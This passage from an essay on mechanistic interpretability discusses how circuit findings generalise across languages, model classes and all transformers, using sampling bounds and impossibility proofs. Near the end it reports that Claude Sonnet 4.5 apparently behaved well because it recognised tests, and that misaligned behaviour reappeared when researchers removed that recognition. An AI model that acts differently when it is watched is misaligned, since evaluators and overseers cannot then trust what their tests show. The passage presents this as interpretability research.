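- **Stability.** Copying them from a sentence with the same meaning in another language should change very little.
- **Language cues.** Altering components that only register which language the text is in should also change very little.

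The circuit's score is the share of tests it passes, and that score must reach a threshold in every language. Researchers set the threshold by running the same tests on placebo circuits, such as random ones, which should rarely pass. The circuit can use different components in different languages, in which case a learned map translates activations from one language's circuit to another's.

This standard is stricter than a faithfulness score on English templates, but it is still a proposal, and Long reports no experimental results. The rule depends on the sentences having the same meaning, and more than one circuit can satisfy it. Combining the tests into one score also means that a circuit could fail every necessity test and still score 75%, if the four kinds of test were equally common. Researchers could prevent this by setting a minimum score for each kind.

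Some experiments suggest that mechanisms can carry over between languages. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) isolated mechanisms within individual languages and tried to transfer them to others. They studied subject-verb agreement, the gender of pronouns, and sentences in which the object moves to the front, as in "which book did she read". They found consistent transfer in all four models tested.

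*Recurrence Is Not Enough* shows why such interventions are necessary. It looked for learned features that were active during translation between English, Chinese and Japanese. In Gemma 2, each of four language combinations gave between 42 and 83 features, but only 22 appeared in all four. Even for those 22, the only evidence was a shared pattern of activity, which is the weakest kind. The paper therefore tested whether a feature that seemed to start the translation still had a causal effect when the languages changed.

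Boguraev and colleagues hope that their results will suggest hypotheses about human language, which would extend a claim beyond neural networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) warns that a mechanism found in a model can only suggest such hypotheses, and that scientists must still test them independently in the relevant field.

### Evidence for a claim about a class of models

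To generalise from some models to a class, a researcher has to define the class and say how the tested models were chosen from it. "All seeds of the 160-million-parameter Pythia" is a clearly defined class, whereas "large language models" leaves open which sizes, training data and architectures count. Trott points out that the field has no accepted idea of what a representative sample of language models would look like. Researchers tend to study models they can download and run without much compute.

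Even an ideal sample gives weaker evidence than one might expect. Suppose a researcher draws five models independently from a class and finds the mechanism in all of them. If a share *p* of the class has the mechanism, the chance of this result is

*p* × *p* × *p* × *p* × *p* = *p*⁵.

If a proportion *p* of the models in a class have a mechanism, the chance that five models drawn at random all have it is *p*⁵. The 95% lower bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, which is the fifth root of 0.05, or about 0.55. Five successes out of five are therefore compatible with a class in which almost half of the models lack the mechanism.

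| Models tested, all with the mechanism | 95% lower bound on its prevalence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 9 | 72% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

A single failure makes a large difference. With four successes out of five, the bound drops to 34%.

These figures assume that the models are independent, but in practice they usually are not. Five seeds of one architecture, trained on the same text, may be a good sample of that architecture's seeds, but they cover only one architecture and one training set. Suppose three of the five models come from the Pythia family and two from GPT-2, and models in the same family always agree. The researcher then has two independent results instead of five, and the lower bound for families is 22%. Similarly, Trott's 36 Pythia models provide evidence about seeds and sizes, but not about the effect of different training data.

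The same problem arises when researchers compare models in pairs. Ten models form 45 pairs, but one unusual model affects nine of them. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026), which measured how well interpretability tools built for one model work in another, therefore reports two confidence intervals, one that treats the pairs as independent and one that accounts for the models they share. The paper also repeated its experiments with five seeds that changed the prompts. When only ten science questions were available for matching two models, the average success rate ranged from 14% to 65% across seeds. A researcher who ran such an experiment once could easily mistake the effect of a poor choice of questions for a difference between models.

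Researchers should also decide in advance what would count as a model having the mechanism. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found that different seeds of the 14-million-parameter Pythia learned to distinguish the senses of ambiguous words in much the same way over the course of training, but their most important attention heads were in different layers. A claim that specifies the layer therefore fails to generalise across these seeds. Researchers would have to test what the heads do to learn whether a claim about function alone still holds. Trott's five kinds of correspondence give names to these options, and Sun and Toneva's congruity test is one way to compare models without first choosing a description.

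### Arguments about all transformers

Testing a sample of models cannot establish a claim about every transformer, because the class includes models nobody has built yet. Such a claim needs an argument from something all transformers share, such as their architecture. The best-developed example concerns the induction task, in which the model must find the previous occurrence of the current token and output the token that followed it.

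Language models usually do this with a previous token head and an induction head in a later layer. This is difficult with a single layer because attention compares the current token with each earlier token only once, when each earlier position contains information about its own token and location but not about its neighbour. *InfoFlow* (2026) explains more generally that, with two layers, the first can identify each token's most relevant neighbour and the second can combine these results.

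Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved this intuition in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. Their proof uses a problem with two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has a list of *k* bits, such as 1, 0, 1, 1, and Bob wants to know one of them, say the third, but Alice doesn't know which. If she can send only one message, it must contain at least *k* bits, because otherwise two different lists would produce the same message and Bob would sometimes be wrong.

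A one-layer transformer that solves the induction task would give Alice a way to send a shorter message. They write a sequence in which Alice's bits fill every second place. Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants and zeros before the others, and the sequence ends with another question mark:

0 **1** 0 **0** ? **1** 0 **1** ?

Alice's bits are in bold. The final question mark previously appeared just before the third bit, which is 1, so the correct output is 1.

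To calculate this output, each attention head takes a weighted average over all the tokens. That average splits into a part that depends on Alice's tokens and a part that depends on Bob's. For each head, Alice has to send only the average over her own tokens and their total weight. The length of her message therefore depends on the size of the transformer and not on the number of bits in her list. Since the message must contain at least *k* bits, the transformer has to satisfy

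*h* × *m* × *p* ≥ (*n* − 1) / 2*C*,

where *h* is the number of heads, *m* the width of the model, *p* the number of bits of precision, *n* the length of the input and *C* a constant. The size of a one-layer transformer must therefore grow in proportion to the input. A two-layer transformer needs only one head per layer, a fixed width, and precision that grows with the logarithm of the input length.

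This result holds for every seed and every training set, which no experiment could show. But it leaves a good deal open.

The inequality may not rule out a single layer of realistic size. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer (*h*), a width of 768 (*m*) and a maximum input of 1,024 tokens. With 16 bits of precision (*p*), *h* × *m* × *p* is 147,456, far more than the input length, so the inequality does not rule out one such layer solving the task. Training may not find that solution, though. Sanford and colleagues cite experiments by Bietti and colleagues in which one-layer transformers were hard to train on the task and two-layer ones were not.

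In the proof, solving the task also means giving the right answer on every possible input, whereas a language model only has to do well on ordinary text. The proof shows that a small one-layer transformer cannot solve the task, but it doesn't show that a deeper one must use a previous token head followed by an induction head. Researchers still have to examine trained models to find out which solution they use.

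In a harder version of the task, the two-hop task, the model looks up a token as before and then repeats the search from the place it has found. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that a one-layer transformer with *k* heads and no MLP blocks cannot solve the task with *k* + 1 hops. The proof uses inputs of 4*k* + 3 tokens, so the limit applies to short inputs as well. For example, a layer with 12 heads cannot solve the 13-hop task on sequences of 51 tokens. However, few natural tasks require 13 successive lookups, and nearly all language models have MLP blocks.

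"All transformers" here means those with standard attention. In *Momentum Attention*, Maitra (2026) changed the attention mechanism so that each position also carries information about how it differs from the previous one. A single layer with this change reached 83.4% accuracy on a related recall task, compared with 1.2% for standard attention. The change supplies the information about neighbouring tokens that a standard transformer needs an earlier layer to provide.

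The training objective can also be a reason to expect a finding to generalise. Trott points out that induction heads help to predict the next token. This explains why training would favour them in many different models, but it does not prove that every model must have them. The explanation can be tested, because it implies that models trained on text without repeated sequences should be unlikely to develop induction heads.

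### The indirect object claim at each scope

The claim about GPT-2 small's circuit can be restated for one model, a class of models or all transformers, and different evidence would support or refute each version.

| Scope | Claim | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, the 15 templates | The 26 heads keep at least 80% of the average logit difference when the other heads output averages | The same result with new names, places and objects | A lower score on those prompts |
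| GPT-2 small, the whole task | The circuit chooses a name in the same way as the model on any sentence of this kind | Agreement on new sentence patterns and on the model's errors, and no equally good rival | Clear disagreement on either |
| All seeds of GPT-2 small with the same training data | At least 90% of seeds have late heads that copy the name that occurs once | Success in 29 out of 29 independently trained seeds | Failure in three of the first five |
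| All transformers | Any transformer that solves the task uses name movers and S-inhibition heads | A proof that nothing else could work | One transformer that solves it differently |

The first claim is well supported. In *Verdict Tier 4*, Mechanistic Validity, a website that grades interpretability findings, identifies a "robust core" of heads on which the original manual analysis, ACDC and EAP-IG all agree. This agreement is reassuring, but the three methods are only partly independent because they all rely on patching or an approximation of it.

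The second claim is false as stated. Nainani and colleagues found that the original circuit did far better than the model when "Mary" appeared three times, and Zhang and colleagues found that it reproduced only 15% of the model's errors. A corrected circuit might match the model more closely, but researchers would have to test it on sentences they had not used to correct it.

The table's numbers for the third claim come from the same calculation as before. If exactly 90% of seeds had these heads, the chance of 29 successes in a row would be slightly less than 5%, and the chance of three or more failures in five would be less than 1%. The evidence from Pythia concerns a broader class of models but supports a looser claim, about most steps of the algorithm rather than all of them.

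Adhikari's two-head transformer refutes the fourth claim, since it solves a version of the task without a chain of name movers and S-inhibition heads. The weaker claim that any standard transformer solving the task must use at least one attention head is still true, because the answer depends on names earlier in the sentence and only attention moves information between positions. We can be certain of this, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how the model chooses between the names.

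### What a single model can show

A claim about a single model can still be important. Trott distinguishes research that describes a particular case from research that seeks general laws, and for the first kind, mapping the circuit in one model can be enough. A single case can also settle whether something is possible. Adhikari's model disproved a claim about all transformers although it was tiny and artificial. Similarly, the circuit in GPT-2 small shows, whether or not it is typical, that a network trained on ordinary text can contain a fairly compact set of heads with recognisable functions.

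A company deciding whether a model is safe to release needs evidence about that model, and a finding that holds for 90% of similar models would be a poor substitute. But further training changes the weights, so the company would have to check whether the finding still held after each update.

Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind had become disappointed with attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks. Their *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, proposes a different standard, judging interpretability by whether it helps with a proxy task. A proxy task is an objective test that stands in for a goal researchers cannot yet measure directly, such as controlling future AI systems.

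The post's main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model whose rate of misaligned behaviour in tests had fallen to 0%, apparently because it could tell when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations associated with recognising tests. When they subtracted it, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. They derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and did not need to know which circuit detected the tests. The post acknowledges that the main difficulty with such experiments is showing that the new behaviour is not just a side effect of the intervention.

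On this view, understanding still counts if it leads to predictions that could turn out to be wrong. For example, if one direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing it should make the model comply, which researchers can test. However, the post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* warns that researchers who study small models such as GPT-2 small can easily end up investigating "weird quirks that will not generalise".

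Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task, like a circuit, must transfer to the situation people care about. A method can pass the proxy test for reasons that don't apply elsewhere. They cite classifiers built on learned features, which failed when the data changed. They think researchers should work out which explanations the proxy test rules out, and under what assumptions, so that they can predict such failures.

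The two positions are closer than they look. Nanda and colleagues give an example of a misleading proxy, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions of lying, and they advise researchers to test their methods on different data. They also cite the disappointing results from classifiers built on learned features, but as evidence that proxy tasks work, since practical tests revealed a weakness that the usual technical measures had missed. The two sides still disagree about whether repeated testing is enough or whether researchers also need a theory of when success will transfer. A theory would be valuable for situations that nobody can test beforehand, but its guarantees hold only if its assumptions are true of the model and data, and checking those assumptions also requires experiments.
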